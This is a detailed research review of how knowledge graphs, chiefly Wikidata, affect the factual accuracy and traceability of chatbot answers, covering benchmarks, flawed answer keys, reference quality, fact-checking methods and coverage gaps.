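*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of models' long answers about rivers, natural disasters and car models of varying popularity. Llama's score fell from 0.58 for the best-known rivers to 0.25 for the least known, from 0.72 to 0.43 for disasters and from 0.53 to 0.32 for cars. GPT-5 scored highest at every level of popularity. Llama and Qwen, another small model, were more accurate on obscure subjects when given Wikipedia pages, but these pages supplied text rather than a knowledge graph.

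The comparisons above, with and without a graph, group questions by structure or by whether the facts are invented, not by how well known the subject is. It is still reasonable to infer that a graph helps most with obscure subjects, because separate findings show that models know less about them and that graphs help where models know less. This inference assumes that the graph covers those subjects.

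Other things besides fame affect how much a model remembers. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate an entry's popularity from seven counts, including page views and links, and add a separate weight for its type. They argue that models retain less about paintings than about fictional characters because texts describe paintings only briefly and characters at length. A fair test of the effect of obscurity would have to compare famous and obscure entries of the same type.

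### Single facts and chains

For a question about a single fact, the graph adds nothing if the model can already recall the fact, and one correct triple is enough if it can't. Questions that depend on a chain of facts leave more room for improvement because the model has to recall every link, but the chain is also harder for the software to retrieve.

Cattaneo and colleagues found that the number of named things in a question matters as well as the number of hops. All their systems did poorly on questions that combine three or more named things, even when the answer was one hop from each. For example, a question might ask which race took place at a certain circuit, in a certain season and with a certain winner. Most retrievers search outwards from each named thing more or less separately, so they don't give priority to the one race that meets every condition. GPT-5-mini alone also failed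 on these questions, so the retrievers were least reliable where the model most needed them.

Compared with ordinary text retrieval, graphs that software extracts from documents also help with questions that combine several facts, but not with simple ones. The literature review in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) cites a study by Linders and Tomczak in which a graph improved answers to multi-hop questions about films but slightly worsened answers to single-hop ones. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that text retrieval was better for simple facts, which are usually in one passage, and that graphs were better at connecting facts from distant passages. The graph methods also fetched redundant material for simple questions.

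### Lists, counts and recent changes

The scores above show little about whether a system can give a complete list. Cattaneo and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains at least one right answer, and 84.5% of Zhang and colleagues' questions have only one answer. A system could score well on either test and still omit most of a long list.

Models undercount when the software retrieves only some of the relevant links. *NGDBench* (2026) gives the example of asking a graph of planned tasks how many tools a last-minute trip to Hawaii uses. The graph lists 12, but the software retrieved only three, so the model answered three. In another example, the software retrieved no relevant links, but the model guessed one from common sense and was correct. An accuracy score would credit the graph for that answer.

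A model can miscount even when it has a complete list. In *OpenQlaw* (2026), researchers gave a model records of flakes that it had found in microscope images and asked for the total. It was exactly right in 40% of trials when the records were plain text and in 42% when they were structured. Its accuracy fell sharply above about 15 records. When the model could call a function that counted the records, it was right in all 684 trials. The study didn't use a knowledge graph, but counting triples in a prompt is the same task, which is another reason to leave counts to a query.

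The graph should have a large advantage on facts that changed recently, if editors have updated it, but there is little direct evidence. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. The models still chose the right drug about 84% of the time, because drug names contain clues, such as the "-penem" ending for antibiotics. The exception was pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer. Its name gives no hint of its use, and the models got that question right once in 12 attempts, while the graph supplied the correct answer.

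A multiple-choice test of thirteen drugs is too small to estimate the benefit for recent facts in general. A model also can't work out a new officeholder or company headquarters from a name, as it might with a drug. A better test would ask a model, with and without the graph, about statements that changed in Wikidata after the model's training ended.

### Graph retrieval against text retrieval

A chatbot without a knowledge graph can still search documents, so it is often more useful to compare retrieval from a graph with retrieval from documents. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) makes this comparison using 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles on Latin American culture, with one multiple-choice question about each. A language model extracted triples from the articles, and a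 small model, Qwen2.5-3B, then answered the questions using either passages from the articles or the triples.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.2% |
| The triples most similar to the question | 75.6% |
| A connected piece of the graph, through a trained component | 89.7% |
| Five passages of text | 93.4% |

Text did better overall, although the trained graph method did better on food, at 93.0% against 87.4%. The graph method also used less than a third as many tokens in the prompt, 875 against 2,814. Poulenard and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to facts that the extraction lost. When they gave the extracting model hints from the test questions, the graph method's score rose to 91.4%. The test design favours text because every answer is in a single article. The multiple-choice format favours the graph method, since a triple that rules out the wrong options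 can lead to a correct answer without stating it.

How much a knowledge graph improves accuracy can depend on which text search it is compared with. In *ENTLORE*, models averaged 52.2% accuracy with a graph extracted from an organisation's documents, 36.0% with a standard search for similar passages, and 52.6% with keyword search, an old method that needs little computing power.

Accuracy also depends on how the software uses the graph. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026), adding triples to passages the software had already found raised accuracy by 0.028 on single-passage questions and lowered it by 0.017 on multi-hop ones, because the triples mostly repeated the passages. When the software used the graph to find additional passages, accuracy improved for every model on questions that spanned several papers.

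A model that searches plain text several times can make up for some of the structure a graph would provide. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared plain text search with five kinds of graph or tree built from documents, under the same retrieval limits. Repeated searching substantially improved the plain text results and narrowed the gap. The graphs kept an advantage on complex multi-hop questions, but building them first adds expense. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) proposes sending simple questions to text search and only complex ones to a graph.

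All these graphs came from the same documents as the text, so they could add structure but not new facts. Wikidata and a set of documents can each contain facts that the other lacks. *FashionKG-RAG* (2026) is one of the few studies that included an existing public graph. On questions about fashion, text retrieval lowered accuracy by 5% to 7%, and the fashion-related part of DBpedia helped only marginally. A graph that the researchers built for the purpose did better. They had an interest in that outcome, but DBpedia's weak result fits the general pattern that broad public graphs help less in specialist fields.

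Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compared text and a knowledge graph as sources for the same 40 invented facts. The models scored 100% with either. Answering the 80 questions from the text took one model call each, while extracting the facts into a graph took 40 calls in total and looking them up took none.

### Graphs against live web search

There appears to be no good comparison of a curated graph with live web search on the same questions and with the same current model. This is a serious gap because people who use a chatbot with web search would want to know what Wikidata adds.

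The nearest attempt to measure this is CRAG, a benchmark that researchers at Meta released in 2024 with 4,409 questions, stored web pages and a simulated knowledge graph. The best models answered at most 34% of the questions correctly on their own, and 44% when they were given the retrieved material in a straightforward way. Because the graph was added to the web pages, the benchmark did not measure the effect of the graph alone. Accuracy was lower on facts that change quickly, less popular subjects and complex questions, where a graph ought to help.

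Newer benchmarks test web search without a graph. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains why even these tests are hard to design well. A question requires search only if its answer is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results, and training data differs between models. The benchmark therefore uses obscure subjects and multi-hop questions as a substitute for questions known to require search.

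Test questions can also bias the comparison towards the source they were written from, whether that is Wikidata or the web. A fair test would collect questions from real users, have people check the answers against primary sources, and run the same model with no tools, with the graph, with web search, and with both. The last condition matters most for a product like Google's AI Mode, which already has web search, because the graph is useful there only for what it adds to the web results.

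### Earlier results

In the best-known early test, in 2023, Juan Sequeda and colleagues asked GPT-4 business questions about an insurance company's database. It answered 16.7% correctly when it wrote queries in SQL, the usual database language, and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph that described the same data. Thornton, Seals-Nutt and Matsuzaki, in *Nutritional Data Integrity in Complex Language Model Applications*, report this as answers "37.5% more accurate", but accuracy rose by 37.5 percentage points, which means it more than tripled.

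The graph in this experiment helped the model write correct queries by describing more clearly what the tables meant, but it added no new facts. A follow-up in 2024 used that description to check the model's queries and had the model repair the faulty ones, which raised accuracy to about 72%. These figures show that describing a database well can make answers more accurate, but they don't show how much Wikidata would improve a chatbot's general knowledge.

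For general questions, researchers mostly used WebQSP, whose questions came from Google's search suggestions and whose answers came from Freebase. In *Mindful-RAG*, Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 scored 61.2% alone and 72.6% with a method that extracted Freebase triples. Their own method, which first had the model identify the question's intent, scored 84%. WebQSP's answer key was poor, however, which makes these gains less reliable.

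### Faulty questions and answer keys

Zhang and colleagues checked over 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand, with two reviewers per question. On average, they judged only 57% to be factually correct. The figure was 52% for WebQSP and 49% for ComplexWebQuestions, which other researchers built from WebQSP. About 30 papers on graph retrieval between 2023 and 2025 had used one or both of these datasets. Zhang and colleagues sampled 60 questions from most of the other datasets, which leaves a margin of error of around 13 points, but the results are too low for that to change the overall conclusion.

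Some of the listed answers are wrong. The answer given for who is married to Bill Clinton's daughter is Chelsea Clinton, who is the daughter, and the answer for where Andy Murray started playing tennis is 2005. Others were once right but are now out of date. Ollanta Humala is listed as the president of Peru "now", but he left office in 2016. Some questions, such as what to do in Atlanta with children, have no factual answer.

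Faulty benchmark answers tend to favor a model that reads the knowledge graph. Freebase stopped accepting changes and closed in 2016, so a model that reads its triples will tend to reproduce the outdated answer and be marked correct, while a model that answers from more recent memory will be marked wrong. In November 2026, Terrenzi and Ayvaz's *Delegate or Pay* still used four Freebase benchmarks. Its worked example, from WebQSP, asks for the head coach of Inter Milan, and the agent correctly follows the graph to Walter Mazzarri, who started in 2013 and has had several successors since.

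High scores on WebQSP are therefore hard to interpret. If 52% of the answers in the key are correct, at least 32 percentage points of an 84% score must come from faulty questions. Some of those points are legitimate, because an incomplete answer list can still contain a right answer, but the rest reward the system for repeating a mistake in the key.

Scoring adds a second problem, because many tests accept only the exact wording of the key. For example, WebQSP counts "Australian dollar" as a wrong answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" because the key is "AUD". Zhang and colleagues therefore had a language model check each mismatch for equivalent meaning. This raised GPT-4o's score on their own questions from 45.3% to 54.2%, a gain of about nine points, compared with six from the best graph agent. In *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*,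 Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025) reviewed nine methods for combining graphs with language models and found that the papers don't explain in detail how they scored the models' replies.

An answer to a counting question can be marked wrong even when the query and the graph are both sound. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) gives the example of a question about how many unique authors have written science fiction novels. The benchmark's query returns 2,892 from DBpedia, and an agent's query returned 1,116. The two queries use different but overlapping DBpedia properties for genre. The benchmark's query also removes duplicates only after counting, so an author with ten novels counts ten times. The benchmark marks the agent's answer wrong, although that answer is easier to defend.

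Newer test sets are better. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of their generated questions and found 96% correct, although Cattaneo and colleagues report that 9.4% of the test questions in that set contain the answer. But both new sets take their answers from Wikidata, so if an entry is wrong, a model that repeats the error will be marked correct. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked Wikidata's answers about obscure subjects against the web. About 95% of the founding years matched, but only 50% of the screenwriters and 25% of the company headquarters, which were often out of date. A test built from Wikidata may therefore mark a model wrong for giving a company's current headquarters.

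## Can an answer be traced to the graph and checked against it?

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a reader can confirm an answer. With a knowledge graph, software can record the triples behind an answer so that a reader can trace them to a source. It can also compare a finished answer with the graph and flag claims that don't match.

### From the sentence to the source

Suppose a chatbot connected to Wikidata replies that Alain Prost won the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix. To trace this, a reader has to get from the sentence to the triple behind it, then to the Wikidata statement that contains the triple, and then to that statement's reference. The reference should lead to a source outside Wikidata, such as Autosport's report on the race. For a recent race, the source could be the official result. Formula 1 (2026) lists Kimi Antonelli first in that year's Monaco Grand Prix, and a contributor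 recording his win can cite that page and the date they read it.

The trail can break at each step. The earlier SPARQL query finds Prost without returning any source, because "wdt:" skips the references. As *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) explains, Wikidata can assert a statement a second time as a plain triple, and that is what the query reads. To reach the reference, it has to go through the statement itself:

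```
SELECT ?winnerLabel ?url WHERE {
  ?race wdt:P276 wd:Q171400 ;
        wdt:P361 wd:Q69614 ;
        p:P1346 ?statement .
  ?statement a wikibase:BestRank ;
             ps:P1346 ?winner .
  ?winner wdt:P31 wd:Q5 .
  OPTIONAL {
    ?statement prov:wasDerivedFrom ?reference .
    ?reference pr:P854 ?url .
  }
  SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en" . }
}
```

Here "p:" leads from the race to the statement, "ps:" from the statement to its value, and "pr:" from the reference to its web address (P854). The BestRank line keeps only the highest-ranked statements, which "wdt:" does automatically. OPTIONAL keeps Prost in the result even if the statement has no web reference.

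Software for chatbots often omits the references, as Wikidata's MCP server does unless the model makes a second call. Some sources are recorded in qualifiers rather than references. In an example from *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026), the per capita income of Albany is 31,800 New Zealand dollars, and a qualifier called "statement supported by" gives the 2018 census as the source. A chatbot that drops qualifiers loses that source.

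The step from the sentence to the triple is the hardest to make reliable, because it depends on the model. Canedo's strict prompt told models to list the triples they had used, but a model writes that list itself, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), Llama 4 Scout answered questions from three benchmarks by choosing only entries from the triples it received, and it named the triples that supported its choice. Between 49% and 72% of the entries it chose were wrong according to the benchmarks' answer keys. A model can cite a real triple and misread the question, for example by naming Sydney as Australia's capital because a triple links the two under "largest city".

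### How good are Wikidata's references?

Wikidata's contributors should base every statement on at least one reference, according to *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*. Many statements have none. A 2014 count by Vrandečić and Krötzsch implies that about 53% of statements had a reference. *Reference statistics in Wikidata topical subsets*, which compares copies of Wikidata from 2016 and 2021, reports about 68%, and *RQSS*, a study from around 2022, reports just over 73%. Wikidata had more than 1.7 billion statements by then, so roughly 450 million had no reference.

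In mid-2026, Wikimedia Deutschland was still building a monthly measure that may provide a newer figure, according to *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*, an entry in Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator. The measure covers only properties that require a citation, so its results won't be directly comparable with the older figures.

Some references are of little use because they show only that a statement's value was imported from Wikipedia or a sister project. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for scoring how richly Wikidata describes an entry, ignores these because they violate Wikidata's referencing policy. It also gives equal weight to the number of references and the number of different ones, so an entry that cites the same database page for every fact scores lower than one with varied sources.

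*RQSS* scores references from 0 to 1 on 34 measures, and its samples of Wikidata averaged 0.58. They did well on accuracy, availability, security and understandability, and worse on completeness, verifiability and objectivity. But several of the measures test only whether a link works, whether it uses a secure connection or whether the reference has the right format, so a reference can pass these tests and still link to a page that doesn't mention the fact.

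*RQSS* summarises a 2017 study in which Piscopo and colleagues had people judge the sources of fewer than 300 statements, then used these judgements to train a program that rated all of Wikidata's English-language external sources. About 70% were relevant to the fact and 80% were authoritative. If those shares still hold, a reader who follows a reference will fairly often find a page that doesn't support the statement.

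Nobody can check more than a billion references by hand. *ProVe* automates the check. It extracts text from the cited page, turns the triple into a sentence, selects the most relevant passages and has a language model judge whether they support the sentence. On pages with plenty of text, it detected support with 87.5% accuracy. An error rate of one in eight is too high for software that deletes references on its own, but low enough for pointing editors to suspicious ones. *ProVe* also can't tell whether the cited page is right, so a false statement may pass the check.

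### What the user gets, and what the licence requires

Products differ in how much of this trail they show the user. Google's account of AI Mode doesn't mention any label for facts from the Knowledge Graph. A knowledge panel usually credits Wikipedia for its opening description and gives dates and places without a source. A chatbot connected to Wikidata through MCP can show the query it ran. Anyone who knows SPARQL can then rerun it, but most people don't know SPARQL.

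Developers could make answers much easier to trace with little work. Every Wikidata entry has a web page, and a link can point to a single property on it. A link can also point to an earlier version of the page, in case an editor changes the value after the chatbot has replied. A chatbot could place such a link next to the claim, along with the reference that the Wikidata statement cites.

The law doesn't require anyone who uses Wikidata's data to name Wikidata or link to it. Its contributors release the data under CC0, which gives up their copyright and related rights as far as the law allows. A company may copy the data, change it, sell it or put it into a chatbot's prompts. Wikipedia's articles have a stricter licence, CC BY-SA, which requires credit and makes people who publish adapted versions use the same licence. DBpedia, whose makers extract it from Wikipedia, has similar terms. So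 a company has to give credit if it reprints a paragraph from Wikipedia's article on the 1986 race, but not if it takes the winner's name from Wikidata.

Under CC0, contributors to Wikidata can give up only the rights they hold. Others may still have rights in a source, such as the special right that European law gives to the makers of databases. Crediting Wikidata is a courtesy, and "Source: Wikidata" is enough for that, but a reader who wants to confirm a claim needs the statement's reference, because that is where the evidence is.

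### Checking an answer after the model has written it

Tracing works only if the software keeps track of the triples while the model is writing. Checking can start from any finished text, including one that a model wrote from memory. A program, often itself a language model, splits the text into claims small enough to be single triples. It links the names in each claim to entries, looks up the triples about those entries and compares them with the claim. For a claim with subject s, property p and value v, and a graph G, there are three possible verdicts:

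- supported, if G contains (s, p, v)
- contradicted, if G contains (s, p, w) for some other value w, and p allows only one value for s
- not found, in all other cases

In the sentence "Alain Prost won the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix, the most glamorous race of the season, over 76 laps and in front of a record crowd", only the winner and the number of laps can be checked against a graph whose entry for the race gives those two facts but nothing about spectators.

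| Claim | Relevant triple | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prost won the race | winner, Alain Prost | Supported |
| The race had 76 laps | number of laps, 78 | Contradicted |
| There was a record crowd | None | Not found |
| It was the season's most glamorous race | None possible | None, because it is an opinion |

A claim can be marked "contradicted" only if the property it concerns has a single value. A race has one number of laps, so an entry of 78 contradicts a claim of 76. But a race's entry can list a second winner, probably the team, so an entry naming Alain Prost as winner doesn't contradict the claim that his team, McLaren, won. A program that treats every different value as a contradiction will reject some true claims.

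A "supported" label can also mislead if the program ignores the dates in the qualifiers. For example, a triple about a former president would then match the claim that this person is president now.

A "not found" result doesn't show whether a claim is true or false, because under the open-world assumption a fact missing from the graph may still be true. A graph without attendance figures, for example, can neither confirm nor rule out a record crowd. The program can also return "not found" because it linked a name to the wrong entry or looked for the wrong property. A chatbot that deletes every such claim will delete many true ones, especially about obscure subjects with short entries, but if it keeps them all without comment, it will let invented claims through. It can instead look for another source or tell the user that it couldn't verify the claim.

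A missing triple is evidence against a claim only if there is a separate reason to think the graph is complete on that point. For example, the 1986 championship had 16 races, so if the graph links all 16 to the season, a claim about a seventeenth is false. A "no value" entry is also evidence against a claim that gives a value.

### Similarity to the graph

Kwan, Omran and Taylor, in *Using Knowledge Graphs and Agentic LLMs for Factuality Text Assessment and Improvement*, built a version of this procedure for Wikidata in 2024. Gemma, an open model from Google, lists the things mentioned in an answer and extracts triples from it. The software finds the Wikidata entry for each triple's subject and fetches that entry's facts. Instead of giving a verdict, it calculates a score for the whole answer:

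FD = (1/|F|) × Σ max sim(p + o, p′ + o′)

For each triple from the answer, the software compares the combined text of the property and value with that of each retrieved fact, using cosine similarity. To save computation, it considers only the three Wikidata properties whose names are closest to the triple's property. The answer's score is the average of the highest similarity for each triple. A score of 1 would mean that every claim matches a fact exactly.

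The software then selects the five facts from the graph that most resemble the text and asks Gemma to add them to the answer if they are relevant. On 35 questions, the average score rose from 0.260 to 0.326.

The higher score is weak evidence that the answers became more accurate. It measures similarity to Wikidata, and the software raised it by inserting facts from Wikidata. An answer can gain points this way and keep all its errors, as happened in the paper's own example, a question about the location of Loxahatchee, Florida. Gemma's first answer placed it in the Gulf Coast region. The revised answer correctly added that it is in Palm Beach County but left the rest unchanged. Palm Beach County is on the Atlantic coast, so the added fact should have exposed the error.

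Similarity is also a poor test of truth because a wrong number can score nearly as high as the right one. For example, "number of laps, 76" and "number of laps, 78" are almost identical as text. The software also retrieves only Wikidata facts that have the same subject as the claim. If Gemma extracts "Alain Prost, won, 1986 Monaco Grand Prix", the software searches Prost's entry, but Wikidata records the winner on the race's entry.

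### A trained detector

KG-Guard, published in June 2026, has a narrower task. It takes the answers a model has chosen from a retrieved part of the graph and estimates whether each one is wrong. It is a small neural network that learned from thousands of examples how right and wrong answers tend to differ in their connections to the question, and it doesn't look up any triples.

The network receives the retrieved triples, with an embedding for each entry and each property. It marks the entries that the question mentions and the ones that the model proposed as answers. It also adds an artificial entry for the question itself, linked to the entries that the question names. Information then passes along the links, so that the numbers for each entry come to reflect its surroundings. For a proposed answer a, the network calculates

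P(a is wrong) = σ(MLP(h_a, z_q))

where h_a is the resulting list of numbers for the answer, z_q is the question's embedding, MLP is a small network that turns the two into one number, and σ converts that number into a probability.

Sawczyn and colleagues tested it on WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and PUGG, a Polish dataset that uses Wikidata. F1 here measures how well a method catches wrong answers.

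| Method | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 0.820 | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| Calling every answer wrong | 0.659 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Asking the model ten times and comparing its answers | 0.612 | 0.840 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with the triples and the model's reasoning | 0.592 | 0.842 | 0.812 |

About 72% of the answers in the sets where KG-Guard scored 0.874 and 0.843 were wrong, so a program that rejects everything scores 0.835. On PUGG, KG-Guard's lead over that program is smaller than the variation between its own training runs. The gap is wider on a measure that rewards ranking wrong answers above right ones, where KG-Guard scores 0.94 on ComplexWebQuestions and 0.90 on PUGG, against 0.72 for rejecting everything. So the detector has learned something useful on all three sets, and it makes no language model calls when it runs. GPT-5-mini was more cautious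 about rejecting answers. On WebQSP, 85% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only 45% of the wrong ones.

The researchers also sent the flagged answers back to Llama 4 Scout and asked it to try again, up to five times. The F1 of its answers rose from 0.595 to 0.725 on WebQSP, from 0.572 to 0.717 on ComplexWebQuestions and from 0.531 to 0.672 on PUGG. Most of the improvement came in the first round. After the fifth round, the detector still flagged answers for a substantial share of questions.

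These gains depend on answer keys that are unreliable for WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions. KG-Guard learned from the keys what counts as wrong, so an answer it flags may be true but missing from the key, and some of the improvement may come from steering the model towards answers the key accepts. The researchers also trained a separate detector for each combination of model, retrieval method and question set, so a company would have to collect its own labelled answers first. KG-Guard also can't recover an answer that the software never retrieved, because the model searches the same triples each time.

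### Choosing among several answers

A language model's second or third answer is sometimes right when its first is wrong. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, use Wikidata to pick the best of a model's answers. The model generates many different answers to a question. Software then finds the shortest paths in Wikidata between each answer and the things named in the question, and turns the paths into text. A small trained model then scores the answers.

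For example, one question is which star of *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. The paths for Leonardo DiCaprio contain the triples "Titanic, cast member, Leonardo DiCaprio" and "Leonardo DiCaprio, place of birth, Los Angeles". A person would want to see these triples as evidence, so the method can provide a trace as well as a ranking.

The table gives the share of Mintaka questions for which the top answer was right. The researchers left out yes/no and counting questions, whose answers have no Wikidata entries.

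| Model that wrote the answers | Its own first choice | Reranked from the text alone | Same reranker with Wikidata paths | Reranked by Qwen2.5 7B, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 24.0% | 36.6% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| Mistral | 46.6% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| Mixtral | 51.7% | 51.6% | 52.7% | 52.2% |

Reranking helped the weakest model most, but the graph contributed little of the gain. For T5-Large, the small reranker raised the score by 12.7 points using only the text of the question and answer, and adding the Wikidata paths raised it by another 2.3. Qwen2.5 7B, a general language model, did even better without the graph, but its score fell to 39.3% when it also received the paths. Mixtral, a stronger model from 2023, gained one point in total. The fourth column shows the best of several ways of adding the paths, which slightly favours the graph.

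On Mintaka, the researchers used the dataset's own links from the questions to Wikidata. On MKQA, another question set, their software had to link the entities, and the same reranker with paths scored 8.9% on T5-Large's answers, compared with 9.3% for the model's top-ranked answer.

A path between two entries doesn't prove that an answer is right, which helps explain the small gains. In one example, the only connection between the writer Louisa May Alcott and the fictional character Ramona Quimby is that both are female. Software can find such a path between almost any two entries, and it doesn't show who wrote what. One of the programs that turned paths into text described both as men. PageRank, one of the most useful numerical features the researchers tested, measures how central an entry is among the paths. That helps identify the likely answer but doesn't check the facts.

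### Long answers

These tests mostly involve short answers to factual questions. Chatbots often write several paragraphs, which are harder to check. In the 2026 workshop paper *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose explain why, using the question of what a microwave oven is good for. A model without a graph might answer that microwaves reheat food, cook simple meals and charge electronic devices. The last claim is false, so a single verdict on the whole answer would either reject two true claims or accept the false one.

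If the model may use only what the graph contains, it might reply only that microwaves reheat food, which is correct but leaves out most of what the user wanted to know. Checking the answer after the model has written it keeps the useful content, but if the answer calls microwaves the best kitchen appliance, no triple can support or contradict that opinion. Dolci and colleagues argue that software should recognise opinions, treat them differently from facts, and check them for bias.

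They also point out that even large curated graphs are incomplete or out of date, so many claims in a long answer will have nothing to match. Existing systems handle this only in part. FLEEK, a 2023 system, extracts each claim, compares it with triples and labels it supported, unsupported or questionable. According to Dolci and colleagues, it doesn't deal with gaps in the graph or give an overall score for an answer.

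The proposed framework would first decide whether a text needs checking, since a short story doesn't. It would then split factual text into claims and search several graphs, starting with the one most likely to cover the subject, such as a biomedical graph for a medical question. The user would get a source for each supported claim, a correction for each unsupported one and a warning for anything it couldn't verify.

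The framework would also estimate the plausibility of unverifiable claims from how well they fit the entries and links already in the graph. This is the riskiest part of the proposal, because false claims from language models are usually plausible. GPTKB's error about the 1986 race, which put Ayrton Senna in second place, would fit the graph well, since Senna was a Formula One driver who raced that season. A plausibility score could make such an unsourced claim look safer than a plain warning would.

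Combining the verdicts is also difficult. If nine claims in a medical answer are right and one gives a dangerous dose, a score of 90% is misleading. Dolci and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail may suit critical uses better, although separate verdicts are more informative. A strict pass mark would fail many good answers, because each extra claim gives the model or the checker another chance to make a mistake. If the checker judged each claim correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would judge all 20 claims in a long answer correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

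The framework is still a design, and the paper identifies the amount of computing required as the main obstacle, because the software has to search large graphs for every claim while the user waits. The paper also describes knowledge graphs as containing "verified factual knowledge curated from trustworthy sources". This is too generous for Wikidata, where about a quarter of statements had no reference in 2022. A checker could account for this by showing whether the matching statement has a reference and whether the cited page supports it.

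## What happens when the graph lacks the fact?

Suppose nobody had entered the triple "1986 Monaco Grand Prix, winner, Alain Prost" in Wikidata. The race's entry would still give its location, championship and number of laps, but a chatbot that relied on it to name the winner could fail in several ways, some obvious to the user and others indistinguishable from correct answers.

### The Monaco question without its answer

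If the chatbot writes the SPARQL query from the earlier example, the query finds the race but no winner, so it returns nothing. A query with a wrong identifier would also return nothing, so an empty result doesn't show whether the fact is missing or the query is faulty. An agent might respond by loosening the query, for example by dropping the condition that the winner must be human. If the entry still listed McLaren as a winner, the looser query would return the team.

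When the software copies triples into the prompt instead, a strict prompt will usually make the model decline, judging by Canedo's results. Under a permissive prompt, the model will probably answer "Alain Prost" from memory. That answer is correct, but if the chatbot adds "Source: Wikidata" because it searched there, the label is false. For a village race that few web pages mention, the same chatbot could invent a name and cite Wikidata for it.

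The model may also take its answer from a neighbouring entry. The triple "1986 Belgian Grand Prix, winner, Nigel Mansell" has the right season, sport and property, so it could easily remain after pruning and supply the only winner named in the prompt. The model could then answer "Nigel Mansell" and cite a genuine triple about the wrong race.

When a fact is missing, counts and yes/no queries can return wrong answers without warning. Prost won at Monaco in 1984, 1985, 1986 and 1988. Without the 1986 triple, a query that counts his wins returns three, and a query that checks whether he won three years in a row returns "false". Under the open-world assumption, three is only a minimum and "false" means only "not shown", but the software receives both in the same form as complete results. The missing triple doesn't affect a list of every driver who has won at Monaco, because Prost's other wins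 keep him on it.

### How gaps add up

Suppose that each fact is in the graph with probability p, and that the gaps are independent of each other. Then the probability that all the facts an answer needs are present is

P(all k facts present) = pᵏ

This applies both to a chain of k links and to a list of k items.

| Probability that a fact is present | Three-link chain survives | Ten-item list is complete |
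|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% |

A missing link in a chain of facts usually produces an empty result, which the chatbot can detect, but a list with missing items looks the same as a complete one. If each fact is in the graph with probability p = 0.9, a ten-item list will contain nine items on average, and a reply with nine correct items and no wrong ones has an F1 of 0.95. Average F1 on a benchmark would therefore stay high even though about two in three of these lists are incomplete.

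Gaps are not really independent, because some entries are much more complete than others. Suppose that half the subjects have every fact and the other half have each fact with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.9, but 55% of ten-item lists are complete, compared with 35% if the gaps were independent. For lists drawn only from the less complete half, the figure is 11%. A single average can therefore make a graph look worse than it is for famous subjects and much better than it is for obscure ones.

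### Counts that somebody has stored

Wikidata also stores some totals directly. For example, a person's entry can have the property "number of children" as well as links to the children themselves. In *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs to Mitigate Counting Hallucinations*, Darari, Ongris and colleagues identified 169 such properties, including numbers of episodes, employees and wins. A query that reads a stored total doesn't need every item to have its own link. This is useful when contributors leave out individual items on purpose, as they may do with a private person's children.

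The paper's example is the Swedish singer Neneh Cherry. Both Gemma 3 4B and Claude Sonnet 4 said she has four children, and Gemma invented names for them. She has three, the number on her Wikidata entry.

Darari and colleagues then tested 1,000 questions of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 answered 14% correctly from memory, 65% when it wrote a query and 78% when it received the entry's triples as text. The last figure rose to 99% when the researchers supplied the right entry, so that the software didn't have to match the name to an entry, a step called entity linking. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, answered 3% correctly from memory and 99% with the right entry's triples, so nearly all the remaining errors came from entity linking.

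The researchers made their questions from totals already in Wikidata, so the test can't show how often Wikidata has a total. A stored total can also go out of date, as a count of a bank's branches soon will. But it can help reveal a gap. If an entry says that somebody has three children but links to only two, a program can warn that one is missing.

### What Wikidata leaves out

Nobody can give a single figure for Wikidata's coverage, because nobody has a list of all the facts it should contain. Its size is a poor guide, since more than 45 million of its entries are scientific papers. For some properties, however, the number of values an entry should have is obvious. Everybody was born somewhere, so a person's entry without a place of birth is missing a fact.

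In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) examined the entries of 6.5 million people as of 6 August 2026. About 80% had a value for sex or gender, 38% had a citizenship and 36% had a place of birth. If each person's birthplace has a 36% chance of being recorded, a list of three people's birthplaces would be complete about 5% of the time. People mostly ask about better-known subjects, whose entries are fuller, but the citizenship and birthplace figures are far below the 0.9 in the example above.

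Coverage is uneven by region. Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of the citizenship statements but 14% of the world's population. Of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.5% are rural, compared with a global baseline of 27%. Part of that difference may come from applying a modern map of towns and villages to people from every century.

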